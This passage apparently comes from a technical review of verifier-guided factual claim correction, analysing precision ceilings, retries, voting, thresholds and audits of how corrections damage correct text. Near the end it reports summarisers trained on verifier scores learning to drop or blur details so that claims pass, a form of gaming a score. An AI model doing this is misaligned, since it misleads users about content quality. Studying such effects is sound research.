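This is the precision ceiling, which doesn't depend on the number of tries. The table shows how the ceiling changes when the verifier improves in one respect at a time, with $p$ at 0.3. The last column gives the share of all rewrites that the verifier judges correctly.

| Verifier | $t$ | $f$ | Ceiling (%) | Verifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63 | 80 |
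| Half as many false acceptances | 0.8 | 0.1 | 77 | 87 |
| No false rejections | 1.0 | 0.2 | 68 | 86 |

Halving the false acceptances raises the ceiling by 14 points, while eliminating false rejections raises it by only 5. The two improved verifiers have nearly the same accuracy, so which one is better for correction can't be judged by accuracy alone.

The odds that an accepted rewrite is correct are $\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$. Halving $f$ doubles these odds, while raising $t$ from 0.8 to its maximum of 1 multiplies them by only 1.25. Raising $t$ would help more if the verifier accepted very few correct rewrites. With $t$ at 0.8, the verifier would have to accept fewer than 2% of wrong rewrites to reach a ceiling of 95%.

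In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit for computer programs. They had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked the passing programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. The passing programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited tries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. They consider false rejections less of a problem, for the reason given above, but note that a verifier could in principle reject every correct solution.

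Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse the same procedure, retrying until the verifier accepts. In their formula, the gain from checking is proportional to $t - f$, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often contributes nothing. But the gain also depends on how often the verifier accepts any answer, so $t - f$ alone can't rank verifiers. In the table, the verifier with the higher ceiling has the lower $t - f$, at 0.7 compared with 0.8 for the verifier without false rejections.

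### How success grows with the number of tries

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer after $N$ tries. It assumes that the tries are independent and that the system picks at random among the accepted candidates. If the verifier accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. For a single editor, the formula is

$$S_N = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

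Here $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any given rewrite, right or wrong. The part in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the $N$ rewrites, and the fraction in front is the precision ceiling. The formula gives the following percentages for the three verifiers above.

| Tries | At least one correct rewrite exists | Original verifier | Half the false acceptances | No false rejections |
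|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 39 | 41 | 47 |
| 5 | 83 | 57 | 65 | 64 |
| 10 | 97 | 63 | 76 | 68 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 63 | 77 | 68 |

With up to four tries, eliminating false rejections helps more than halving false acceptances, because a rejected good rewrite may be the only one. From five tries on, halving false acceptances helps more. After 20 tries, the editor has almost certainly written a correct sentence, but with the original verifier the system still outputs a wrong one in more than a third of cases.

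Iyengar's data also show a large gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. Llama 3 8B eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time.

The ceiling is lower still when some claims are harder than others. Suppose the editor's rewrites are correct 55% of the time for easy claims and 5% of the time for hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average is still 30%. With the original verifier, the ceiling is 83% for easy claims and 17% for hard ones. If the system retries each claim until the verifier accepts a rewrite, 50% of claims end up correct instead of 63%.

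This also explains why Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of tries, even though each try was independent of the last. Programs for easy problems passed early, so later acceptances came mostly from hard problems, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a benefit of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, accepting a program was worthwhile only if it had more than an 80% chance of being correct, and the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of tries was zero.

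A better editor raises the ceiling by raising $p$, but it may also raise $f$, because its mistakes can be harder to detect. In Iyengar's analysis of one programming benchmark, the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. If a stronger editor doubled $p$ from 0.3 to 0.6, the ceiling would rise from 63% to 86% if $f$ stayed at 0.2, but only to 75% if $f$ also doubled. For verifiers that output a score, Iyengar could remove this effect by adjusting the threshold separately for each model. Error rates measured with one editor therefore may not apply to another.

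### Asking the verifier again

An obvious remedy is to check each rewrite several times and take a majority vote. This helps if the verifier's mistakes are random, but not if it tends to make the same mistake about the same sentence. Iyengar works out when it does harm. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the rates at which a majority of $k$ checks accepts correct and wrong candidates. Then $k$ checks lower the precision ceiling compared with one check if and only if

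$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and each check accepts them with probability 0.75. The other 40% are easy to spot, and each check accepts them with probability 0.05. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%, because it accepts all the convincing ones and none of the others. Suppose also that the verifier always accepts the same 90% of correct answers and always rejects the rest, so voting changes nothing for them. If 40% of answers are correct, voting lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

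Voting can help even when it makes the verifier accept more wrong answers, as long as accepted correct answers increase by a larger factor. If each check accepted each correct answer with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many checks would accept them all, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. For each check, a language model picked at random from a set of eight judged the answer. The table compares a single check with a majority vote of nine checks.

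| Effect of nine checks instead of one | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling | 0.717 to 0.718 | 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Problems with a lower ceiling | 61% | |
| Problems with a higher ceiling | | 86% |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, so voting mostly confirmed shared mistakes. The actual success rate hardly changed there, but on GPQA it rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question.

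A trained classifier such as VENCE's verifier normally gives the same sentence and evidence the same score, so running it again adds no information. A second check has to come from a different model, and it is useful only if that model makes different mistakes.

### Strict thresholds and the ROC curve

Most verifiers output a score, so another remedy is to accept only very high scores. Whether this works depends on the verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the rate of correct acceptances, $t$, against the rate of false acceptances, $f$, for every possible threshold. A threshold that accepts everything gives the top right corner, where both rates are 1. As the threshold rises, the point moves down and left towards the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing.

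The precision ceiling depends on $t/f$, the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve. In the following invented example, verifiers A and B have the same $t$ at each threshold, and $p$ is 0.3.

| Threshold | $t$ | $f$ for A | $f$ for B | Ceiling for A (%) | Ceiling for B (%) | Average tries with A | Average tries with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 63 | 63 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
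| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 81 | 81 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 81 | 98 | 13.5 | 16.3 |

Both verifiers improve when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Raising it to 0.99 makes B almost perfect but doesn't improve A, which then takes more than twice as many tries as at 0.9. A doesn't improve because it gives some wrong rewrites its highest scores.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove the general result. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $T'(0)$, accuracy approaches

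$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + (1-p)}$$

as the threshold becomes stricter and the number of tries grows. This is the precision ceiling with $t/f$ replaced by the slope at the origin, which is 10 for A and 100 for B. If the verifier can accept some correct answers without accepting any wrong ones, the limit is 100%. Generating a fixed number of answers and keeping the one with the highest score leads to the same limit. For a given average number of tries, a threshold does at least as well as this, provided that the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right.

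A small trial reveals little about this limit. Accuracy depends on the top right of the curve when the threshold is lenient and the system needs few tries, but on the part near the origin when the threshold is strict and it needs many. A and B would look equally good if tested only at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any given number of tries are generally compatible with a final accuracy of 0% or 100%. Even if the curve is concave, so that more tries can't reduce accuracy, the same results are compatible with either no further improvement or an eventual accuracy of 100%.

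Their experiments show the same thing on a smaller scale. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, several verifiers did almost equally well when choosing among up to three answers, but their performance diverged when there were more. Across the whole test set, verifiers based on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same with few tries but differently with more.

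If the curve isn't concave, extra tries can make the result worse. This happens when wrong answers are overrepresented among the highest scores, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a high-scoring wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, also warn that oversampling can lead a language model to a worse answer. A score that works well for one task may be less reliable at its highest values for another. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers was right 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for judges that only accept or reject. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less than a single check by one judge (46–49%).

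### From mathematics and code to claims

These experiments use mathematics, programming and science questions, where an answer key or a large set of tests can settle whether an answer is correct. The precision ceiling also applies to claims, because it follows from counting alone, and Stroebl and colleagues stress that their theoretical result doesn't depend on the domain. But the numbers from these experiments don't apply to claims, so tests on claims are needed to measure how often a verifier accepts false ones and how that rate changes with the threshold.

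Iyengar's formula also treats tries as independent, an assumption that fits claims less well. Iyengar acknowledges that duplicates and near-duplicates may distort the formula's predictions, and an editor that changes a word or two in a short claim will often propose the same sentence again. If the verifier wrongly rejects the only good correction, it will do so every time, so further tries won't help as much as the formula predicts.

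The second problem is how to define a correct edit. If the goal is to correct the original error, accepting a supported but uninformative rewrite such as "One True Thing is a film" is a false acceptance. Better NLI cannot prevent it, because the evidence does support the rewrite.

Chen and colleagues' human raters judged that 81.3% of T5MC's outputs were supported, but that only 55.3% corrected the error. A perfect verifier of support would pass all the supported outputs, so at most 68% (55.3/81.3) of those it passed would be real corrections. For VENCE, the same calculation gives at most 89%. The difference has to come from the way VENCE edits, since the hypothetical verifier is the same for both.

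### What VENCE converges to

Iyengar's formula doesn't apply directly to VENCE because VENCE doesn't draw independent rewrites, but its sampler has a similar limit. The longer the sampler runs, the closer it gets to the distribution defined by its energy function, which depends partly on the verifier's support score. If the verifier gives a false sentence a high score, the distribution assigns that sentence too much probability, and running the sampler longer doesn't correct the error. VENCE's SARI score stops rising after about 15 steps, which is consistent with this limit, although the limits of the editor's proposals could also explain it.

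The energy formula implies at least three ways this can go wrong. The examples below use invented scores and assume that all sentences are equally fluent.

In the simplest case, the verifier scores a false sentence as high as the true one. Suppose the claim is "One True Thing came out in 1989", and the evidence gives 1998 for the film and 1994 for the novel behind it. The verifier does not distinguish the two dates and gives the 1998 and 1994 versions the same support score, 0.90. Each version changes one word, so VENCE visits them equally often and has no basis for choosing between them. If the false 1994 version scores 0.95 instead, VENCE visits it only about 6% more often than the true one. But the final step picks the sentence with the lowest energy, so even this small scoring error makes the false date win whenever VENCE has accepted both versions.

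In other cases, the verifier scores the true sentence higher, but the penalty for edit distance outweighs the difference. Correcting "a German film" to "an American film" changes two words, because the article changes too, while the false edit "a French film" changes only one. With the energy terms unweighted, as in the paper, each changed word divides a sentence's probability by $e$, or about 2.7, so the true sentence has to score more than 2.7 times as high as the false one to make up for its extra word.

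| Sentence | Words changed | Support score (weaker verifier) | Share of visits (%) | Support score (better verifier) | Share of visits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a German film | 0 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.02 | 13 |
| a French film | 1 | 0.40 | 50 | 0.02 | 5 |
| an American film | 2 | 0.94 | 43 | 0.94 | 82 |

The shares assume a very long run restricted to these three sentences. The weaker verifier gives the French film sentence a score of 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. VENCE would still output that sentence because it has the lowest energy. Running more steps would not raise the American film's share above 43%.

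A larger weight on the verifier makes this less likely. If the settings in Chen and colleagues' released code are weights, the French film would need a score of about 0.87 to win. But a larger weight also makes it easier for a small difference in score, such as 0.94 versus 0.95, to outweigh the fluency and distance terms, and that difference may have nothing to do with the facts. Changing the weight can change which mistakes VENCE makes, but it can't add information that the scores lack.

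In the third failure, a claim has two errors, and correcting only one may hardly raise the support score. The table shows this for the claim "The German film One True Thing came out in 1989" and compares an ordinary verifier with a hypothetical one that gives partial credit.

| Sentence | Words changed | Ordinary verifier | Verifier with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The German film One True Thing came out in 1989 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
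| The German film One True Thing came out in 1998 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| The American film One True Thing came out in 1998 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With the ordinary verifier, correcting the year multiplies the support score by 1.5, but the extra changed word divides the probability by 2.7. If VENCE is as likely to propose each change as its reverse, it accepts the correction with probability 0.55 and accepts a later proposal to restore the wrong year with certainty. It reaches the full correction only if it fixes the country before it undoes the first fix, and it has only 20 steps to do so. With partial credit, it would accept the first correction with certainty and the reversal with probability 0.18.

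Chen and colleagues' verifier isn't designed to measure degrees of support, which matters most when a claim contains more than one error. The researchers call for verifiers that can distinguish degrees of factual error. FEVER labels a claim REFUTED whether it has one error or two, so training pushes the support scores for both kinds of claim towards zero. A more accurate classifier trained on these labels could make the problem worse, because it would give the original claim and the half-corrected one almost identical scores. The probability of accepting the first correction would then fall to about 0.37.

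### How small errors compound during writing

When a verifier steers an editor word by word, the editor acts on many scores in a row. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* how slight errors in such scores can add up to a large one.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a generator writes strings of a, b and c, choosing each letter with equal probability. The goal is a random string without any c. An ideal verifier would score each unfinished string by its chance of ending up without a c, and the generator would then choose a and b equally often. If the verifier instead overrates every string that currently ends in a by 10%, no score is off by more than 10%, but the generator chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, at every step. It writes a string of seven a's about 1.4 times as often as it should, and a string of 100 a's about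 105 times as often. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the overall distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length until it reaches its maximum, so short claims are less at risk than long answers.

A late verifier can be worse than an inaccurate one. In a second example, the verifier gives the right score one step too late, so every possible next letter gets the same score and the generator has no guidance in choosing between them. The score can still show that the previous letter was a bad choice, but this is useful only if the generator can go back and change it.

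Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, can delete tokens it has already generated. At each step, it does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is the language model's probability for it multiplied by the verifier's score for the longer text. The weight for deleting the last token is the verifier's score for the current text. If the verifier overrates the beginning of a text, VGB is more likely to generate that beginning, but all the continuations then score poorly, so VGB tends to delete it.

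These weights make errors in the scores of unfinished texts cancel, so those errors slow VGB down but don't distort its result. In the long run, how often VGB visits a finished text depends on the language model's probability for that text and the text's own score, not on the scores of its unfinished versions. If the errors stay within a fixed factor, the number of steps in one run grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

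VGB is guaranteed to produce texts in the right proportions only if it has an exact score for finished texts, such as a test for the letter c. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without one, VGB still keeps errors from compounding, but no method can be sure of reaching the right proportions. Claim correction has no exact final score, because the same kind of imperfect verifier also judges the finished sentence. Backtracking can keep errors from building up as that sentence is written, but the final check still limits the result.

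VENCE can delete text it has inserted, and the long-run probability of a sentence depends only on that sentence's own energy. VENCE's verifier also scores complete sentences. Errors are more likely to compound in methods such as Lango and Dušek's, which score unfinished text and never remove a word.

In Rohatgi and colleagues' experiments, VGB helped most with long texts and uneven difficulty. When Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with the method that never backtracks. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the test cases and on their variety. In another experiment, the model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings. VGB needed more computation in most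 of the experiments.

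## What happens to the text when the verifier is wrong?

The editor can try again if the verifier wrongly rejects a rewrite, but when the verifier wrongly rejects the original text, the system edits a sentence that was already correct. The edit may be harmless, but it may also introduce an error or make the sentence vaguer or shorter until the verifier accepts it. If the verifier wrongly accepts a sentence, the error stays in the text.

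Two audits from 2026 traced single statements through correction to measure how often wrong verdicts damage the text. Both used prompted language models as verifiers, so their error rates don't apply directly to trained NLI models such as VENCE's. The kinds of damage are more likely to apply, because they depend mainly on what the editor does with the verdict.

### Correcting answers about heart disease

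Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory, in six or seven sentences each. 100 questions described a patient from a published case report, and 60 asked for specific facts. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into single claims, and a search system retrieved five passages for each claim from four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the verifier, then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. If it refuted any claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer using the verifier's one-sentence explanations, and the check began again, for up to three rewrites. Three runs with each of four versions of the search system produced 1,920 final answers.

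The verifier marked 606 claims as refuted on the first pass, and the researchers checked every one by hand. The same claim often appeared in several runs or with several search systems, so the table also counts distinct claims.

| Result of the manual check | Refuted claims | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real error: contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier mistake: consistent with the guidelines | 235 | 75 |
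| Correct according to another source, not contradicted by the guidelines | 50 | 18 |
| Follows a different version of a guideline | 37 | 8 |

Only 47% of the refuted claims were classed as real errors, though the true share may be somewhat higher. A practising internist reviewed the distinct claims that the researchers had provisionally classed as real errors and reclassified three of them, but the paper describes no such review of the claims classed as verifier mistakes. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims and passages, it also refuted 113 of the 235 supposed mistakes. If all 113 were real errors, the share would rise to 66%, but the two models come from the same company and could both have misread the passages.

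The next table shows how the distinct claims ended up after correction.

| Outcome | Real errors | Correct claims refuted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Turned into a new error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

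Correction fixed 64.4% of the real errors. But it also turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into errors and weakened another 17, damaging 43% of the correct claims in total. Most of the new errors therefore came from mistaken refutations rather than failed attempts to fix real errors. Correction also weakened 11 of the 18 claims that another source supported.

This happened because GPT-5.4 was told to fix claims that contained no error. It made some claims wrong, made others vaguer, and left others unchanged, so the verifier refuted them again. The verifier's explanations may have made this worse, because a mistaken explanation can suggest a specific wrong change. VENCE's verifier provides only scores and gradients, so a mistake favors some change without suggesting what to write.

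### How many errors were left

The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers, of which 27 were correct and 49 were real errors. Of those errors, 26 were original errors that correction hadn't resolved, 17 (35%) were introduced by correction, and 6 had other origins. Correction may have introduced more than these 17 errors, because 44 refuted claims in the audit, counting repeats, ended as new errors, and the verifier may have accepted many of them after the rewrite.

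The 49 errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%). Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced false content roughly tenfold, from 284 to 32, but this compares 284 claims with 32 answers. The number of false claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six.

Both counts also leave out errors that the verifier accepted. To estimate these, the internist judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five that were wrong. The sample deliberately included claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, and adjusting for this gives an error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The verifier accepted 14,274 claims in total, so it probably missed about 452 errors, more than the 284 it caught.

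| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the verifier refuted | 284 | 49 |
| Errors that the verifier accepted (estimate) | 452 | 452 |
| Total | 736 | 501 |

Assuming the rewrites left accepted claims unchanged, these figures imply that correction removed about a third of the errors, not nine tenths. The ends of the confidence interval give reductions of 19% and 62%. The 452 errors average about one for every four answers, so the share of answers with an error must be far higher than 1.7%.

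The estimate is rough because it is based on five wrong claims and one expert. The errors were small, and none of the claims was made up. Two of them, in different answers, gave the same wrong heart rate threshold, 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. But wrong thresholds were also the most common type of error the verifier caught, and in medicine a slightly wrong threshold can change a treatment.

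Masimov and colleagues also report that a single run caught only 36–41% of the 59 distinct errors. Each run started from a newly written answer that may not have contained all 59, so the verifier didn't necessarily miss the rest.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of acting on a rejection. Their texts came from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported passages. A trained detector picked out 916 answers as likely to contain such passages, and a program split them into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the source supported each claim. The probability of "Yes", as a share of the two, served as the support score. It was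 below 0.5 for 3,014 claims, which went on to one of three treatments:

- Deletion removes the claim.
- Substitution replaces it with the most similar piece of the source, or deletes it if that piece fails a check.
- Rewriting asks a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, for a corrected version. If this fails the check, the system tries substitution and then deletion.

In one example, a claim gave a woman's arrest date and said she could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Another claim described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. Substitution replaced it with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming", which the source supports but which has nothing to do with the ambiance.

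Three language models then judged whether each complete answer still contained anything unsupported.

| | Unchanged | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retained (%) | 100 | 64.3 | 74.8 | 80.1 |
| Answers with unsupported content, according to Qwen (%) | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| According to Llama (%) | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| According to Gemma (%) | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

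All three judges ranked the treatments in the same order. Deletion left the fewest answers with unsupported content but kept the least text, while rewriting left the most such answers and kept the most text. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. Deletion lowered the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points according to Qwen but by only 4 according to Gemma. Qwen was also the verifier, so the system had already removed the kind of claim Qwen was likely to mark. Agreement between pairs of judges was moderate at best, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.07 and 0.48. The judges also found unsupported content in 74%, 78% and 98% of the original answers that human annotators had considered clean.

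An answer counts as unsupported if the judge marks even one passage, so deleting claims at random would also lower the share of unsupported answers. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't test random deletion, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from deleting the right claims. They point out that a system can score arbitrarily well on such a measure by deleting more of the answer. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were still useful.

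### How often the verifier accepted right and wrong claims

The annotators' marks can be used to check the verifier. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to positions in the original answers. The verifier rejected 2,584 of these, and 1,035 of the rejected claims overlapped a passage that the annotators had marked as unsupported, a precision of 0.401. It accepted another 171 claims that overlapped marked passages, so its recall was 0.858. About 60% of the matched claims that the deletion treatment removed therefore contained nothing that the annotators considered unsupported.

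The same counts give the acceptance rates that determine the precision ceiling. The verifier accepted 171 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (14%) and 4,166 of the 5,715 supported claims (73%). At these rates, if 30% of an editor's rewrites were right, at most 69% of the accepted ones would be. The table repeats the calculation for a lenient and a strict threshold.

| Threshold | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims accepted (%) | Ceiling if 30% of rewrites are right (%) |
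|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 21 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 14 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 61 | 9 | 75 |

A stricter threshold raises the limit on how accurate the edited text can be, but it also makes the verifier reject more of the original text that was correct. At a threshold of 0.9, it rejects 39% of that text. Wrongly rejecting a rewrite leads to another attempt, while wrongly rejecting a sentence already in the answer leads to an unnecessary edit. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to decide both whether to edit a sentence and whether to accept a rewrite.

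These rates come from original claims and may not hold for rewrites. The rewriter works only on claims the verifier has rejected, which may be unusually hard to judge. It also writes with access to the source, so its mistakes may look more plausible.

### The check before a rewrite is accepted

Mulakkayala and colleagues call their check on new text a "do-no-harm" gate. It looks for numbers, dates and names that don't occur in the source, and then the verifier scores the edited text. In the rewriting treatment, Qwen-2.5-7B proposed 1,686 rewrites for the 3,014 rejected claims, and 913 of them passed. The system replaced another 459 claims by substitution and deleted the remaining 1,642, more than half of the rejected claims.

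If the verifier had the same error rates on rewrites as on original claims, the 54% pass rate would mean, as a rough guess, that about 68% of the rewrites were right, and the ceiling would be 92%. If only 30% had been right, the verifier would have accepted about 32% of them. But the pass rate would also be high if the verifier accepted wrong rewrites more readily than wrong originals. Only human ratings of the 913 accepted rewrites could separate the two explanations.

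The search for new numbers and names doesn't depend on the verifier, so it would catch an invented date that the verifier missed. It wouldn't catch a number that is in the source but attached to the wrong thing in the edit. Neither part of the gate tests whether the new sentence is about the same subject as the old one, so the sentence about the menu passed.

False rejections also matter. In the substitution treatment, only 766 candidates passed, although all candidates came from the source and so couldn't contain a number or name missing from it. Some claims may have had no suitable candidate, but in other cases the verifier may have rejected text taken from the document it was checking against.

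### Edits to text that was already correct

The annotators considered 176 of the 916 answers fully supported, but the system edited 83.5% of these. With deletion, these edited answers lost an average of 2.7 claims each.

Such a high rate is unsurprising because the verifier rejected 27% of supported claims and the answers contained about nine claims on average. If each of nine correct claims independently has a 27% chance of rejection, the chance of at least one rejection is 94%. Even with a 5% chance per claim, it would be 37%. Long answers are therefore much more likely to be edited unnecessarily than the single short claims in FECDATA.

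Some of these edits may have been justified, because annotators can miss errors. The 176 answers were also hard cases, since the detector had wrongly flagged all of them.

A third audit found a similar imbalance between accepted and rejected claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 300 claims from language models' answers and compared their labels with those of an automatic verifier that searches the web.

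| Audit | Accepted claims that were right (%) | Rejected claims that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Masimov and colleagues | 97 | 47 |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues | 96 | 40 |
| Amatya and colleagues | 97 | 65 |

The audits define right and wrong differently, and the third covers only claims on which both annotators agreed. In the first two audits, most claims were right, so even a modest rate of false rejections was enough for them to outnumber the real errors. A developer who checked only the accepted claims would think all three verifiers were excellent.

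Systems without a separate verifier also edit too much. In *CLFEC*'s tests on Chinese professional writing, a method that gave DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved passages made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in error-free texts, more than the 0.72 needed in texts that mixed several types of error. An agent-based version made 0.39 in the error-free texts.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give an exact formula for the balance between repair and damage. If a share $w$ of the claims is wrong before correction, the share that is wrong afterwards has two parts:

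$$w_{\text{after}} = \underbrace{w\,(1 - s\,r)}_{\text{errors left}} + \underbrace{(1 - w)\,m\,b}_{\text{new errors}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of errors that the verifier detects, and $r$ is the share of detected errors that the editor fixes. $m$ is the share of correct claims that the verifier flags by mistake, and $b$ is the share of those flagged claims that the editor makes incorrect. Weakening doesn't appear in the formula because a weakened claim still counts as correct.

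Their verifier looks up formulas and measured values in databases and gives the editor the right value. For molecular formulas, 22% of the models' claims were wrong, the verifier detected 82% of the errors, and the editor fixed 97% of those. With these rates, the first part of the formula gives a remaining error rate of 4.5%, close to the 4% that the researchers observed. An NLI verifier doesn't give the editor the right value, and the cardiology system fixed only 64% of the distinct errors it found.

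Combining rates from the two main audits shows roughly when correction helps. Suppose the verifier flags 86% of errors and 27% of correct claims, as in the RAGTruth audit, and the editor fixes 64% of the flagged errors and breaks 20% of the flagged correct claims, as in the cardiology audit. Correction then reduces the number of errors only if more than about 9% of the claims start out wrong. If every claim is already correct, correction can only add errors. Polat and colleagues saw signs of this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which gave all 35 physical constants correctly without correction but only 97% and 94% with it. These differences are one or two constants and could be chance, but every loss began with a false flag.

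Some false flags come from the evidence rather than the verifier's reading of it. Polat and colleagues' system flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property of semiconductors, and 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held calculated ones, which are systematically lower. The same problem occurs when a claim follows a different version of a guideline from the one used as evidence, and a better NLI model wouldn't solve it.

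*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* recommends measuring corrections and new errors separately. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about company finances. They listed the facts a complete answer needs, then counted how many missing facts each method recovered and how many correct ones it lost. If a method recovers a share $f$ of the missing facts and loses a share $d$ of the correct ones, it helps on average only when the draft lacks more than $d/(f+d)$ of the facts.

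| Method | Missing facts recovered (%) | Correct facts lost (%) | Break-even share of missing facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general check and revision | 8.1 | 6.7 | 45 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7 | 4.8 | 29 |
| RARR | 13.8 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 14.6 | 2.1 | 13 |

A general instruction to check and revise is worthwhile only for drafts that are nearly half wrong. Guo and colleagues' method edits only the drafts that seem likely to benefit, and restricts each edit to adding a fact or replacing a particular passage. In one test with 135 questions, this method produced 48 correct answers, compared with 42 for the unedited drafts and 37 when the model could rewrite freely. The same model wrote, checked and revised the answers in these experiments, so they show how much limiting the edits matters but don't measure the effect of a separate verifier.

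### Weakening and the entailment score

Edits guided by a support score are at particular risk of weakening a claim, because a vaguer sentence is easier to support. VENCE's energy formula shows how this can happen to a true claim. Suppose the verifier mistakenly gives "One True Thing is a drama film" a support score of only 0.30, and gives "One True Thing is a film" 0.95. Deleting "drama" lowers the verifier term from 1.20 to 0.05 and raises the distance term by 1. If the two sentences are equally fluent, the shorter one has lower energy, so VENCE prefers it. Chen and colleagues report one SARI score for supported and refuted claims together, so we can't tell from their results how often VENCE damages true claims.

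An editor trained on the verifier's scores can learn to weaken sentences habitually. The clearest evidence comes from Roit and colleagues, who used a trained NLI model as the verifier. They examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the summariser had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with a broader description. For example, one summary dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a statement that two people were arrested, and another said that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Another 16 summaries made a different statement altogether, and some changed in more than one way.

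Dropping an unsupported detail from a summary is often right, but a model can learn to shorten too much. The smallest model that Roit and colleagues trained, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while the larger models' summaries changed length only slightly under the same settings.

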